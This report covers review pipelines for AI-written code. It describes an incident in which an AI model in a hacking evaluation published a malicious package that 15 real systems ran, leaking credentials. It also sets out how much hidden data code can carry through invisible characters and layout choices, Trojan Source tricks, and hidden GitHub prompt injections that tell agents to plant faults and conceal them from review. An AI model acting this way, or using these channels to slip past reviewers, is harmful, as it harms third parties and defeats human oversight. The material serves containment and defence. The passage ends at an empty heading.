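# Human review of AI-generated code and designs: how output is copied, checked and released, and what review misses

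## What a review pipeline for AI output is, and what it has to stop

A review pipeline is the series of steps that an AI system's output goes through before anyone uses it. For software, this usually means transferring the files, checking them, approving them and building the program. For a chip, a machine part or a biological molecule, fabrication replaces the build. Most organisations already had a similar process for their employees' work. But some large software companies report that AI systems now write most of their new code, and the systems write it faster than staff can read it. Most faults in that code will be ordinary mistakes, though a person or the AI system itself could insert some deliberately to cause harm.

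### One change, from request to use

In a hypothetical case, customers of an online accounting service complain that large reports fail to download, and an engineer asks a coding agent (an AI system that can read files, edit them and run programs) to fix the problem.

In the first stage, generation, the agent reads the complaint, the relevant parts of the company's code and perhaps some documentation on the web. It edits four files, runs the company's tests and revises its edits until they pass.

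The edited files then have to get from the machine where the agent worked to the company's shared store of code. Most companies use an ordinary network copy and don't think of it as a separate step. Under containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach and what may leave it, the transfer becomes a separate step, and any file that crosses the boundary could carry something unwanted.

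The change then goes to review as a pull request, which is a proposed code change that its author submits for checking before it joins the rest of the code. Automated tests run, and an AI reviewer may leave remarks. An AI reviewer is an AI system that reads proposed changes and comments on, approves or repairs them. A colleague of the engineer also reads as much as time allows, typically the lines that the agent added and removed and a little of the surrounding text, rather than the whole program.

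Someone with authority then approves and merges the change. Approval is separate from review, because a person can approve a change that nobody has read.

During the build, a compiler and other tools turn the source text into the program that computers run. They also fetch packages, often many, which are components that other people wrote and published. The colleague who read the four files did not read these packages. Harm can also enter at this stage without appearing in the source at all. In the xz backdoor of 2024, for example, the instructions that activated the harmful code were only in the release archive.

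Finally, the company puts the new program on its servers, where it starts to handle customers' data. The reviewer judged perhaps two hundred lines of text, but the servers run a compiled program made from those lines and much else.

### Where code review came from

Programmers read one another's code long before this tooling existed. In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described a formal procedure for doing so. In a Fagan inspection, a small team with fixed roles (a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester) studied the material in advance and then met. One member talked the others through the code piece by piece while they looked for errors. Afterwards, the moderator checked that the author had corrected what they found. The process was thorough but took many working hours.

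*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes today's code review, a lightweight successor to earlier practice that requires no meeting. The author opens a pull request, and the author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers. They comment on particular lines, and the author responds with revisions until somebody accepts or rejects the change. Besides finding defects, review is now also meant to spread knowledge of the code and a sense of shared ownership. The paper does not list catching a colleague who acts in bad faith among the aims. Whether people should keep reviewing code is now in dispute. The paper cites StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review, as well as guidelines from the security foundation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project that require a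 human reviewer for every pull request.

### How much of the code AI writes

The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures are self-reported. The count covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining code includes machine-generated files that no human typed.

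More recently, Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude made more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change in what was counted. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a researcher at the AI safety group examined similar claims around October 2025 and concluded that they were not true at the time.

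In April 2026, Google said AI wrote 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that, according to the company, human developers then review that code. By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the percentage meaningful because, he said, AI now influences nearly every line the company ships.

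The volume of code per person is arguably the more important number for review, but it is also the less reliable one. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the prospectus, the average engineer's daily contribution for the third quarter is more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing. Anthropic fairly warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review the lines whether or not they were worth writing. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds the same after the adoption of AI agents, using data from 718 firms.

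### Accidental faults and planted faults

An accidental fault is an error nobody intended, such as a software bug. A planted fault is a harmful feature that someone deliberately put into code or a design and made to look harmless. The same flaw can be either one. A missing check on the length of an input is a common mistake, but leaving it out on purpose is also a good way to give an attacker access. How the fault got there affects how well a given check works.

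Suppose there are 100 ways to write a certain security hole, and a scanner recognises 90 of them. A programmer who writes one of the 100 at random by mistake will be caught 90% of the time. A saboteur with a copy of the same scanner can test different versions and submit one that passes, so the scanner will never catch them. A saboteur who knows less about the checks will succeed less often, but will still tend to choose versions that the checks cover badly.

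Testing has a similar weakness. If the repair to the download feature is wrong, some customer will soon try to download a report and complain, but a planted fault can stay hidden until something triggers it. For example, a login routine could work perfectly except that it also accepts one particular password of thirty random characters. No test will find that password by chance, and no customer will complain about it.

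Evidence about accidental faults does not transfer easily to planted ones. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai reported 30% more submissions and a third fewer rollbacks (cases where engineers reverse a change they have already submitted) in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, an AI system that Google's engineers use for coding. That is encouraging about accidental faults, though four weeks is a short time. But engineers only roll back a change when they notice something wrong with it, so rollback counts would miss a well-hidden planted fault.

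Anthropic's AI reviewer, a version of Claude, reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a respectable share given that those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, although they hadn't been selected for getting past Claude.

Of the developers asked by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said that AI tools clear up the low-level problems for them. This division of labour seems sensible for accidental faults, but reviewers who rely on it may miss a planted fault, which could easily be one low-level detail in a change whose design and stated intent are both fine.

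### Three ways for harm to get in

An outsider can influence the model without access to the organisation's systems. They can poison the training data by publishing text that will end up in it and that teaches the model to write insecure code under a particular condition. They can also use prompt injection, which means leaving instructions in something the agent will read during a task, such as a bug report or a web page, so that the model follows them as if the engineer had typed them. In both cases, the engineer who submits the change can vouch for it in good faith.

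An insider has legitimate access and can ask the model for a backdoor outright, or ask for a clean change and alter it before submission. Insiders know which kinds of change their colleagues skim, and some of them can approve changes. They can also now blame the model if a malicious change is discovered.

Finally, the model might do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic lists this first among the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, warning of "harmful actions that no user or third party directed" (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). The cause might be a misunderstood task or a goal that the model acquired in training. A coding agent that has read the company's code and tests knows a fair amount of what an insider knows about the checks.

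Most defences help against only one or two of these. Vetting staff won't stop poisoned training data, for example, and a dishonest employee can still do harm if the only defence is filtering what an agent reads. Checking the output can help against all of them, because the harmful lines have to appear there whoever is responsible. This is probably the best argument for spending effort on the review pipeline.

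### The package incident of July 2026

Several steps can fail together, as they did in a case Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, were testing the hacking skills of a model named Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had made internet access available.

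Inside the fictional network, Claude found a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers. One step was to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package of that name existed. Claude built a malicious package and published it under that name so that the company's machines would install it. To register with PyPI it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to pay for a number, then found a free email provider that did not block it. Early in the run, Claude had written in its reasoning that such a step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

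The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent out the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic learned of the episode only when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-out by its own models.

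The transfer step was an open path that nobody knew about, and no person reviewed or approved the package before it went public. Two automated checks came later. PyPI's check worked, but an hour too late for 15 machines. The security company's scanner had to run the code to examine it, and was compromised as a result.

The case counts as harm from the model's own behaviour, but it is not a clear example, because the testers had told Claude to attack something and Claude was wrong about what was real. Anthropic regards the three incidents in its account as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That distinction made no difference to the owners of the 15 systems. Anthropic also says that Claude went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

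### The chance that a fault gets through

Three quantities make it possible to compare one pipeline with another. Coverage, c, is the share of all output that is actually reviewed. The detection rate, d, is the share of faults that reviewers find in the material they review. The escape probability, e, is the chance that a fault passes the whole pipeline. With a single check, review stops a fault only if the fault lies in material that someone reviews and the reviewer then finds it, which happens with probability c × d. Hence

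e = 1 − c × d

If reviewers read 60% of all changes and find half of the faults in what they read, then e = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and seven faults in ten get through. Reading every change with the same care would lower e to 0.5, and finding every fault in the same 60% would lower it to 0.4. Neither improvement alone would stop every fault, because e cannot fall below 1 − c or below 1 − d.

The formula assumes that faults occur in random places, which is reasonable for accidents, but someone who plants a fault can choose where to put it. If they can predict which 40% will go unread (say, because reviewers always skip test data files), they can put the fault there, and its escape probability is 1. Choosing at random which changes to read removes that advantage. A detection rate d measured on ordinary bugs is also likely to be too high for faults designed to pass review.

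With several checks in a row, the escape probabilities multiply if the checks fail independently. Two checks that let through 70% and 50% of faults would together let through 35%. The checks don't fail independently when a fault is built to pass both, and may not when two AI reviewers share a blind spot. An attacker who plants ten independent faults, each with a 35% chance of escaping, gets at least one through about 99% of the time, unless a reviewer who catches one recognises it as deliberate and looks for the others.

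## Retyping, copying and converting output before it leaves an isolated system

An organisation that isolates an AI system must decide how to transfer the system's output to the outside. Staff can copy the files unchanged, convert them into a simpler form with software, or retype them by hand. The choice affects how much content leaves unnoticed, and retyping also introduces errors.

### Lampson's leaking program

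Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before AI systems wrote code. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on his confidential data. The program might not work as advertised, or it might leak the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program. The customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence, whereas a leak would generally leave no sign.

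A planted fault is bad performance too, but if it waits for a trigger, the evidence may arrive only with the damage.

Lampson listed every way he could think of for a program to leak data. The program could write the data to a file that its owner reads later. It could encode the data in the bill for its services, because the owner has to receive a copy. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a second program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, since its purpose is to carry information, and the changes in speed a covert channel, since nobody meant them to carry any.

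His strict remedy was to let the customer determine everything that enters these channels, much as a purchase order fixes the price before the supplier accepts it. He also thought customers might tolerate a limited leak. If the form of the bill were suitably restricted, a program could pass on only a few bits or tens of bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the legitimate channels would reduce efficiency only a little, but closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

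For a coding agent, the code takes the place of the bill. The customer can restrict the code's form but can't fix its contents in advance, because that would mean writing it himself. A program of several thousand lines can carry much more than tens of bits of hidden information. Timing is easier to handle than it was for Lampson, because the organisation can release finished output in batches at fixed hours.

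### What a copied file carries

Copying a file off an isolated system transfers every byte, including many that no reader will look at. Its name is copied too, and perhaps its dates and permissions. A word-processor document may also contain its author's name and earlier revisions, and a code repository normally includes its history, with passages that have since been deleted.

The file can also attack the program that opens it, doing harm before a reviewer has read any of it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the software around coding agents, lists several ways this can happen. An archive can expand into far more data than its declared size. It can contain file paths that lead out of the destination folder, so that unpacking it writes elsewhere on the disk. A program can have a name that ends in .txt.

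Transcription means re-entering output by hand or by scanning paper, so that no original file crosses the boundary. A typist working from a printout creates a new file from the characters he can see, so malformed archives, metadata and invisible characters stay behind. But the program's logic crosses intact, so a login routine that accepts a secret extra password will still accept it after being retyped.

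Software can do part of this cleaning through normalisation, which means rewriting output into one standard form.

| In the output | Copying | Normalisation | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed archive or disguised program | Crosses | Stays behind, unless it takes over the converter | Stays behind |
| Metadata and edit history | Crosses | Mostly stays behind | Stays behind |
| Invisible characters | Crosses | Stays behind | Stays behind |
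| Spacing and other layout | Crosses | Stays behind | Visible layout crosses |
| Names, order, choice of method | Crosses | Partly crosses | Crosses |
| Fault in the logic | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

### How much a program can carry unseen

A hidden channel carries information in features of an output that its reader does not look at. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines, and on each line the AI system can choose once between two forms that don't change how the program works, such as single or double quotation marks around a piece of text. Each choice carries one bit, so the program can carry 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kB. That is enough for about 200 words of English or 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

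Invisible characters can hold more data. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of nearly every writing system, includes many of them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 Unicode characters that seemed likely to be invisible. In a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style data file, 130 of them had no visible effect, although some may show up in other programs. Choosing one of 130 characters encodes log₂ 130 ≈ 7 bits. One such character per line would bring the capacity to almost 9 kB, and the sender could add more than one per line.

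The order of items can also carry information. Twenty functions that work in any order can be arranged in 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, enough to encode another 61 bits.

A message hidden in the output does harm only if a receiver outside the system can decode it. The receiver could be a human accomplice, or perhaps another copy of the same model that later works on the code. The message might contain a customer's data or a password that the model came across during its task.

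Normalisation removes free choices from the output. An automatic formatter sets all spacing, line breaks and quotation marks by fixed rules, so every variant that differs only in layout becomes the same text. A filter that allows only the plain characters of an English keyboard removes invisible ones. Another tool can sort the functions alphabetically where their order makes no difference, but the sender keeps some control over the order by choosing the names, unless the tool replaces those too.

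Normalisation starts to make review harder when it changes names. A tool could rename every variable v1, v2 and so on, which would prevent the names from carrying any hidden information. But a reviewer who has to work out that v17 means the customer's balance will read more slowly and probably miss more. Deleting comments, the explanatory notes that don't affect what the code does, involves the same trade-off. An organisation that worries more about planted faults than about leaks should probably keep the names.

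No normaliser can reduce all equivalent programs to one, because the same task allows different methods and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Assuming that one two-way choice per fifty lines survives, the 10,000-line program would still carry 200 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit key. Adding random noise to the channel does little to help. Lampson pointed out that a sender can use error-correcting codes to get a message through reliably, only more slowly.

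Normalisation can also destroy evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and raising an alert if the cleaning removed control or format characters. An ordinary program has little reason to contain a run of invisible characters, so if one turns up in the output of an isolated AI system, the organisation will want to know and to examine everything else the system produced.

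### When the screen shows a different program

Besides carrying messages, invisible characters can make a program look harmless on the screen but do something else when it runs, as Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* (2021).

The method uses invisible Unicode control characters that change the direction in which text appears. They exist so that people can mix right-to-left languages, such as Hebrew and Arabic, with English. If a file contains a right-to-left control character, the letters a, b, c and a control character that ends the effect, the screen shows c b a. A compiler still processes the characters in the order they are stored in the file.

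Control characters in the middle of code usually cause an error, but most languages allow them inside comments and quoted text. Boucher and Anderson therefore put them there, and chose them so that the rearranged text on screen also looked like valid code.

"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" presents working attacks in 12 languages that use invisible characters to make code appear on screen in a different order from the one in the file. In a Python example, a function appears to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word "return", which ends a function, appears to be part of a comment. In the file it is just outside the comment, so the function ends before the subtraction and Alice still has 100. In a C example, a check that the user is an administrator looks like working code but is inside a comment, so the program skips it.

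Letters that look alike allow a related trick. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions whose names both looked like sayHello, one with a Latin H and the other with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages, though not with every compiler. An attacker could use it to replace a function that protects passwords with one that also sends them elsewhere. Nearly all the compilers they tried reported an error when a function name contained invisible characters.

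Copying gives no protection, since the control characters survive copy and paste in most browsers, editors and operating systems. Retyping removes the attack because the typist enters the program shown on the screen, which is the one the reviewer approved, so the administrator check becomes real code. Someone retyping the two sayHello functions would press the same H key for both, and in many languages the compiler would then report a duplicate name.

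The technical fix is simple. Boucher and Anderson proposed that compilers reject the direction marks, or at least those without a matching end mark, which would still allow ordinary comments in Hebrew or Arabic. Programmers who need the marks in their program's output can write them as visible codes. Organisations can also scan for the nine characters before each build and stop the build if they find one. Editors can show the marks, as vim already did in 2021.

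Getting everyone to adopt the fix was harder. TechTarget reported that, at the time of the disclosure, about half of the compiler maintainers Boucher and Anderson had contacted were working on patches or had promised them. Critics said the technique was not new, and some maintainers argued that such warnings belong in separate checking tools rather than in compilers. By the 2023 version of the paper, many of the largest compilers, editors and code-hosting sites had defences, but no language specification had changed. An organisation need not find out which of its tools are safe, because the scan before the build takes little effort.

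### Text on GitHub that only AI agents receive

Differences between displayed and stored text also matter for an AI system's input. GitHub, a website where software projects store and discuss their code, does not display text marked as an HTML comment. An AI agent reading the same discussion usually gets the raw text, including the hidden part. Someone can therefore hide a prompt injection in a bug report that looks ordinary to the project's staff.

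Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. About 4.9 million items, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, most of it notes for human editors and markers for software tools. Two AI models in succession narrowed these down to 13,141 items, of which 7,890 contained only text from the projects' own templates. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and found that 2,281 addressed AI agents.

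Most of these were friendly. In 1,519 cases projects used hidden markers to coordinate their own agents, in 374 the text steered what an AI system wrote, and in 345 it restricted agents or was meant to expose them. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. These counts are lower bounds, because they leave out instructions in plain view and anything the two models missed. Between June and September 2026 the overall rate rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because more projects used hidden markers to coordinate their agents.

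The attackers often knew which agent they were targeting. One issue on the page of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, looks like a routine report about access keys with special characters. It contains hidden instructions for the project's duplicate-detection agent to run a command that would expose an access token. Another attack asked an agent to plant a fault in a small game program. The program's owner had a coding agent build features that players requested, and one request contained hidden instructions to award the requester a million points whenever anyone used the new command, keep this secret during review, and disguise the name if necessary.

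Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. The smallest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, at least partly followed eight of them, and the other four models followed none. With the HTML comments removed, no attack worked on any model. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in practice, but it supports stripping hidden text before an agent reads it. Planted text can mislead AI reviewers in the same way.

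Removing all hidden text would also break the projects' own markers, so Nakibly and Babo advise projects to remove what outsiders wrote and keep what members and the projects' own tools wrote. Few projects seem to clean up after an attack. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged.

Nakibly and Babo also checked the introductory pages of two million popular projects for several hiding techniques and found hidden text meant for AI agents in 107 of them. The text was in HTML comments in 105 cases and in invisible Unicode in one. Scanning only for unusual characters would have missed nearly all of it.

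### The PGP source code on paper

The best-documented transcription of a large program is that of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program, in the 1990s. US rules restricted the export of encryption software in electronic form but allowed the export of books. PGP's author had already published its source code in print once, as *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) explains. For version 5.0, his company printed the code again, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into files. Green (1997) recalled a hearing at which a US government lawyer had meanwhile told a federal court that foreigners were incapable of retyping or scanning such code.

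Scanning and correcting the printed source code of PGP 5.0i was possible but slow. The code filled 12 books with over 6,000 pages, and more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on it, according to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). That is about ten minutes a page. Each volunteer received 100 scanned pages and a program to help correct them, according to Green's *New PGP signatures* (1997). Grant reported in *More PGP volunteers needed* (1997) that his hundred pages took about twelve hours. A group of about 20 finished the last pages at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands in August 1997.

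Each printed line had a checksum, a short code computed from the characters on that line. After scanning, the computer calculated the code again, and a mismatch showed the volunteer which line contained an error. The calculation included blank space. The printers had given tabs a visible symbol, but a tab could hide ordinary spaces next to it, according to a message in *Comments on PGP5.0 OCR* (1997). Antonomasia, a proofreader, wrote in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997) that a tab could hide from zero to eight spaces, with no way to tell from the paper how many. Grant spent most of his twelve hours on spaces and tabs.

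The scanning software also treated the code as ordinary language and misread "cfb" as "cib", for example. It misread some checksums too, so a correct line could look wrong. Antonomasia estimated that comments took up perhaps 30% of the proofreading and suggested leaving them out.

For the next version, PGP 5.5, two people scanned and corrected 5,000 pages in roughly 100 hours over the Christmas holidays. Even if each of them worked the full 100 hours, they spent less than two and a half minutes a page. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) includes an explanation by one of them, Teun Nijssen. The new books made tabs and repeated spaces visible, a new repair program corrected typical scanning errors, and the scanner had an automatic page feeder. For a section of binary data, they discarded the scan of every page with an error and scanned the page again,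 which reduced the number of bad pages from 217 to 30 and then to 6.

The format mattered more than the effort, as later users also found. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used the same tools, which it credits to PGP's company, for its 1998 book on breaking the DES cipher. But it printed the pages too small, and people had to correct many spaces and semicolons by hand, according to the *README file for Cracking_DES.zip*.

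The PGP volunteers trusted the code and wanted an exact copy, whereas an organisation that transcribes the output of an untrusted AI system wants to lose anything the reader cannot see. A checksum that includes invisible spaces would force the typist to reproduce any message hidden in them. Antonomasia suggested a checksum that ignores blank space wherever it has no meaning, which would suit both purposes. Somebody in the 1997 discussion also proposed printing the code as a book of two-dimensional barcodes. This would have saved a lot of work, but for containment it would be no better than copying the file, since nobody can read a barcode.

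### How many errors retyping adds

Typists make mistakes, and the usual check, comparing the copy with the original by eye, works badly. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods of entering data sheets into a computer. Some typed the data once, others typed it once and then checked it by eye, and the rest typed it twice and had software flag the differences. Visual checking left about thirty times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Very few of the errors were blanks or impossible values.

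The students entered research data, and error rates may differ for program code. A compiler will reject many slips, such as a missing bracket or a misspelled name, but it won't detect a 6 typed for an 8, or "less than" typed for "less than or equal to".

Some assumed numbers give a rough idea of how long retyping takes and how many errors it introduces. If the 10,000-line program averages 40 characters per line, it has 400,000 characters. At 200 characters a minute, one typist needs about 33 hours to enter it. Double entry takes about 67 hours, plus the time to resolve the differences. If the typist leaves one uncorrected error per thousand characters, the single-entry version contains 400 errors. If the compiler catches nine in ten of them, 40 remain, and each may be a fault that was not in the original.

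With double entry, an error survives only if both typists make it. If each independently mistypes one character in a thousand, both will mistype the same character about once in a million. That averages 0.4 cases in the whole program, and fewer in which they type the same wrong character. In practice their errors won't be fully independent, since both may read a lower-case l as the digit 1 on the same poor printout. Someone also has to check roughly 800 differences against the original. *README OCR*, a note on recovering old program listings, describes comparing several typed copies as "a hellish and time-consuming task".

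A typist can transcribe about 10,000 lines in a working week, or half that with double entry. This may be acceptable for a short patch, a set of machine settings or a chemical recipe, but it is far too slow for organisations whose AI systems write most of their code. Retyping is also a weak form of review. The typist sees every line but is trying to copy it accurately, not looking for faults, and a typist acting in bad faith can add one.

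### One-way links and file conversion

Governments and companies that run isolated networks rarely retype anything, and many use a one-way link, or data diode, instead. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever the software does. The receiving side cannot confirm that data arrived or request it again, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error correction. When the link carries data out of an isolated system, nobody can use it to send commands in. It does not examine the data, so a Trojan Source attack would pass through unchanged.

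The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published design patterns for importing and exporting data. In the import pattern, a converter rewrites each complex file in a simple format, and a separate verifier then checks the result against strict rules. The two are separate because the converter has to open the original file, which might take control of it. Even then, the converter can only send on what the verifier accepts. The verifier belongs to the trusted base, the parts of a checking process that must be correct for its verdict to be reliable. It handles only simple data, so its developers can keep it small and test it thoroughly. For exports, the main additional check is whether someone with the authority to approve the release has done so.

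Source code suits this arrangement well because it is plain text. A verifier could accept only keyboard characters and lines of limited length, and reject any file that changes when the standard formatter runs on it. That would stop malformed files, invisible characters and variations in layout with almost no labour, and without the 400 typing errors. It makes retyping unnecessary for most code. An organisation might still prefer paper if it doubts its own converter or will not allow any electronic connection.

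US agencies and their contractors combine technical checks with human ones when they move files from a classified system to one at a lower level. In assured file transfer, they allow only approved file formats and examine the files for content that ordinary viewing would not show. In reliable human review, a trained person inspects the material for classified information and decides whether it may leave. The reviewer can recognise a secret paragraph but has no way to notice a message hidden in the order of twenty functions.

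## How well human reviewers find deliberately hidden faults

Formatters, converters and typists do not change a program's logic, so somebody still has to judge what the code does. In most organisations, a colleague does this by reading the change. Researchers can measure a reader's detection rate, d, by giving the same flawed program to many people and counting how many report the flaw. In the experiments described here, people rather than AI systems wrote the programs, and the flaws were of kinds that programmers often introduce by accident.

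### Thirty reviewers and one web application

A Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, describes an experiment published in 2013. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) of three common types. In SQL injection, the program lets the database run text from a visitor as a command. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers, and cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend.

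None of the 30 reviewers found all seven faults. Their overall effectiveness was low and varied a lot between reviewers. Neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness, so an organisation can't pick its best reviewers by experience or education. It would have to test them, for example by adding known faults to the changes they review.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how sure they have to be before they report a fault, and not only in how much they notice. If so, an organisation that discourages false alarms would also lose some real detections. A simpler explanation is that some of the 30 worked harder and reported more of both.

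### The same mistake in two forms

These 30 knew they were looking for security flaws, but most colleagues who review a pull request aren't told to look for them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to everyday review. They got valid responses from 146 people, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review and didn't mention security.

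Every copy of the change contained an ordinary bug and one vulnerability, in which the program used outside input without checking it. The researchers randomly assigned one of two versions of the vulnerability. In one, the program put the input straight into a database command, a textbook case of SQL injection. In the other, it accepted any whole number as an amount, so a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number.

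After the first review, the researchers told everybody that the change contained a vulnerability, but not which kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the unchecked number, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The odds are the number of people who found the flaw divided by the number who didn't, which gives 52/28 ≈ 1.86 for SQL injection and 14/52 ≈ 0.27 for the unchecked number, a ratio of 6.9. In terms of probability, 65% found the SQL injection and 21% found the unchecked number, so SQL injection was about three times as likely to be found.

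The gap is still large, given that the two flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy. Participants who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had met it before, so they seem to have recognised a pattern. To catch the other flaw, a reader had to ask, without any cue in the code, what would happen if somebody typed a negative number.

Once warned, 20 of the 80 people who had missed their vulnerability found it, and most of the 20 said that they had been reading for something else the first time. A few had noticed the flaw at once but weren't confident enough to report it. The other 60, or 41% of all participants, still didn't find the problem when they reread a short piece of code that they now knew was vulnerable. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number said that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Over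 the whole group, though, people who found the bug were not significantly more or less likely to find the vulnerability.

Years of professional programming made no significant difference here either. Participants who often reviewed code did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing it.

### A sentence about security

If people miss flaws because they are reading for something else, telling them what to look for should help. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking 150 participants to review a 160-line code change that registered users of a web service. The change had two vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break.

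The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. They asked the first group, of 33 people, simply to review the code. They told the second, of 41, that they were interested in security issues, and explained what a vulnerability is. The third, of 35, got the same instruction and a checklist of 22 questions, adapted from a well-known OWASP checklist. The last, of 41, got the same instruction and a checklist of seven questions, all relevant to this particular change.

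Of the 33 people who did not get the instruction, one (3%) noticed the password in the log and seven (21%) noticed MD5. Of the 41 who got only the instruction, 19 (46%) noticed the password and 25 (61%) noticed MD5.

The paper's abstract says the instruction increased the probability of detection eight times, but that figure is an odds ratio, as in the earlier experiment. When both vulnerabilities and all three instructed groups are pooled, the share of successful detections rose from 12% to 54%, or about 4.5 times. This is a very large effect for an instruction that takes almost no effort to give, and organisations that don't already give it probably should.

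The checklists added no significant benefit, even the short one, which asked about both flaws. With groups of about 40 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit but is unlikely to have missed a large one. A few participants ignored the list or read it only after they had finished. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One wrote that they had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, so a question about the strength of the method would not have helped them.

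Knowledge also explains the only success in the uninstructed group. The person who noticed the password works at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of logging. Two security engineers who tried the task before the experiment read the code before seeing the checklist and pointed out both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a specialist could evidently find the flaws.

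Developers' accounts of how they review are a poor guide to how well they find hidden faults. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issue they look for. Nine mentioned security, although most of the 182 worked on software where security matters. After the questionnaire mentioned security, 111 said that they always consider it. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers think security is somebody else's job. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed MD5 because "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment".

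It is less clear how long the effect of an instruction lasts. The participants read the instruction once, before one short task. A reviewer who sees the same sentence above every pull request for a year, and rarely finds anything, may stop noticing it.

### From common flaws to planted ones

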